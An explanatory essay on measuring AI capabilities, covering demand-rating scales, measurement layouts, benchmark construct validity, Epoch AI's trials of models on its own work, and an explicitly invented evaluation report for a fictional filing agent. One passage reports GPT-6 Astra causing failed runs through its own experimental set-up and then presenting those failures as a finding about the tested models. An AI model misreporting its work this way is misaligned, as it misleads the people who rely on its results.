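Evaluators often rate a task's difficulty by how long people take or how many of them solve it. This can put tasks in the wrong order for machines. People took a median of one minute on Kelly and colleagues' image and spatial questions, so solving time would rate these questions as easy, yet misread images caused most of the models' wrong answers. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes most people several minutes, but an agent with a calculator does it at once.

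Evaluators can instead estimate difficulty from how well other AI models do, but the scale then depends on which models they include. If next year's models all train heavily on filing invoices, invoice tasks will look easier relative to other tasks, and an older agent's estimated ability may change even though the agent hasn't. This is less of a problem in human testing, because the population of test-takers changes slowly.

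*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) avoids both problems by rating what a task requires. Eleven of its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and paying attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which can affect an agent's success without changing the ability the task needs. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, but they need no more skill with numbers.

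Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three examples for every level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the people's agreed ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

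### Ability profiles

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a logistic curve, and define the ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, but that figure depends on the mix of questions. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would have lowered its accuracy to below 40%. Its ability would have stayed at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

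A model's abilities make up its profile, which an evaluator can compare with the demands of a new task. If a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low and its strength in the third doesn't compensate.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict its chance of success on a question from the question's 19 ratings. On familiar kinds of questions, these predictors separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which included fine-tuned language models, and their probabilities were more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks that were absent from their training data, they clearly beat the alternatives. Such predictions are much more useful than an average score, because a user who knows only that DeepSeek-R1 scored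 79.8% on a mathematics competition can't tell which problems it will get wrong.

The method also takes fairly little testing. Zhou and colleagues got consistent profiles after removing most of the questions with redundant ratings, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of a benchmark. But the evidence comes from text questions and from models released by early 2025, so it is weaker for agents that work through many steps.

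A profile helps with an uneven agent only if the agent's performance varies with the demands of the tasks. It can clearly show that an agent reasons well but knows little chemistry. The failures on Humanity's First Exam would be harder to predict this way, because the best models usually failed only one of the four prompts in a family, and all four should get similar demand ratings.

### Measurement layouts

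*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (John Burden and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related method, called a measurement layout, for agents that act in an environment. An expert first models which abilities each feature of a task requires and how those abilities combine. Software then estimates the abilities that would best explain the agent's results, with a margin of uncertainty for each.

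As a simplified example, suppose an agent reaches food it can see in 90% of tests and food that has rolled behind a wall, at the same distance, in 45%. If getting the hidden food requires both reaching it and remembering where it went, then

P(success) = P(reaches the place) × P(remembers the place)

so the chance that the agent remembers is 0.45/0.9, or 50%. Averaging the two kinds of test would give 67.5% and conceal the weak memory.

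The researchers applied layouts to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest based on tests of animal intelligence, and to 30 synthetic agents in tests of whether an agent knows that hidden objects still exist. The conclusions depend on the expert's model being right. If the wall also makes the food harder to reach, the layout in the example will misclassify a navigation problem as a memory problem. Zhou and colleagues add that such approaches don't scale well, because experts have to build the model and label the tests.

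### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

The label on a score matters as much as the number. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts. They found that many benchmarks had vague or disputed definitions of what they tested, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Their advice includes defining the ability precisely, choosing tasks that isolate it, and analysing the errors.

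The ratings by Zhou and colleagues point to the same weakness. Many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were meant to test, or also required other abilities. For example, a model can fail a reasoning test because it lacks background knowledge.

A test can support the claim that the office agent follows the $500 filing rule, but not the claim that it understands accounting, even if it files every invoice correctly.

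### One number or a profile?

A single number pools all the data, so chance affects it less than it affects each of 18 separate scores, and a developer can't pick out the most flattering part. Epoch AI's index also allows comparisons between models released years apart, after the older benchmarks have become too easy. But a value on such a scale is hard to interpret. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone* raises this problem for a score of 2.54 on a closely related scale, and adds human results to make the scores easier to understand.

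The overall leader may also be the wrong choice for a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A lead of two or three points might be within the margin of error. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026 to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty (*Our latest work*).

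Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method and the results from October. Graders checked each piece of work against a list of requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

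The next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), came out on 17 November and reports that none of six models met the employee standard. The two newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of the benchmark index, but their hand-graded averages on Epoch's work were 82% and 65%. This 17-point gap disappears if the measure is only whether Epoch could hand over a task, because both models score zero.

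One likely reason for the 17-point gap is that the index draws on benchmarks, which mostly have clear instructions and easily graded answers. In the October round, models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Running the experiment was well-defined work, but noticing that the set-up had caused the failures took judgement.

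The trial covers a small number of tasks at one organisation, so it doesn't establish that Claude Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. It is good evidence that models that tie on the index can differ greatly on a particular job. Even benchmarks based on professional work have this limitation. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that because the tasks in these benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, high scores would mean that people delegate more of their work to AI, not that AI does whole jobs.

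Epoch's decisions depended on results for individual tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. It could not have told from an average of 65% across the other tasks that this one was ready for partial automation.

### A one-page report

An evaluator can report a few headline scores with the evidence needed to interpret them. The example report below is about Filer, an office agent that watched a recording of a clerk applying the $500 rule. Both Filer and the figures are invented.

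| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Filer will put any invoice over $500 in Review and any other in Paid, whatever its supplier, due date or position in the pile. |
| Conditions | Testers wrote 40 new invoices, half of them over $500, with amount unrelated to supplier, due date or position. Fresh copies of Filer attempted each one six times, in the harness the company will use. No run ended in a refusal or a software error. |
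| Single-run score | 204 of 240 runs, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 95%, because the sample is 40 invoices, not 240 independent cases. |
| Repeated-run scores | Pass@4 is 90% and pass^4 is 80%. Filer got 32 invoices right every time, four right half the time and four wrong every time. |
| Controls | Without the recording, Filer scored 49%. An agent sorting by supplier would score 50%. |
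| Transfer drop | Filer scored 100% on the clerk's original invoices, 15 points higher than on new ones. With the rule in words, the drop was 14 points, so copying explains about one point. Filer scored 81% in a different accounting program and 83% after a recording of the opposite rule. |
| Gap between explaining and doing | Filer stated the rule correctly in 29 of 30 sessions (97%), 12 points above its filing score. After correcting the filing score for guessing, the gap is 27 points. |
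| Pattern of errors | The four invoices it always got wrong had two pages, with a subtotal under $500 on the first and a total over $500 on the second. The four it got right half the time were for $500 to $520. |
| Internal evidence | None, because the developer keeps the weights secret. When testers changed "$800" to "$80" in Filer's written reasoning and removed the invoice from its input, it switched folders in 18 of 20 runs. |
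| Verdict and scope | Filer has grasped the rule and is not just copying the clerk or sorting by supplier. This applies to one-page invoices in the two programs tested. It is unreliable just above $500 and misreads two-page invoices, so a person should file both kinds. |
| Remaining doubt | Filer made no mistakes on the other 32 invoices, but it could still fail on up to about 9% of invoices like them. The testers also chose the two exceptions after seeing the results, so they should check them on new invoices before Filer works unattended. |
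| What would overturn the verdict | Repeated mistakes on one-page invoices well above or below $500, a score near 50% on another company's invoices, or evidence that the test invoices had leaked. A new model or harness would require a new test. |
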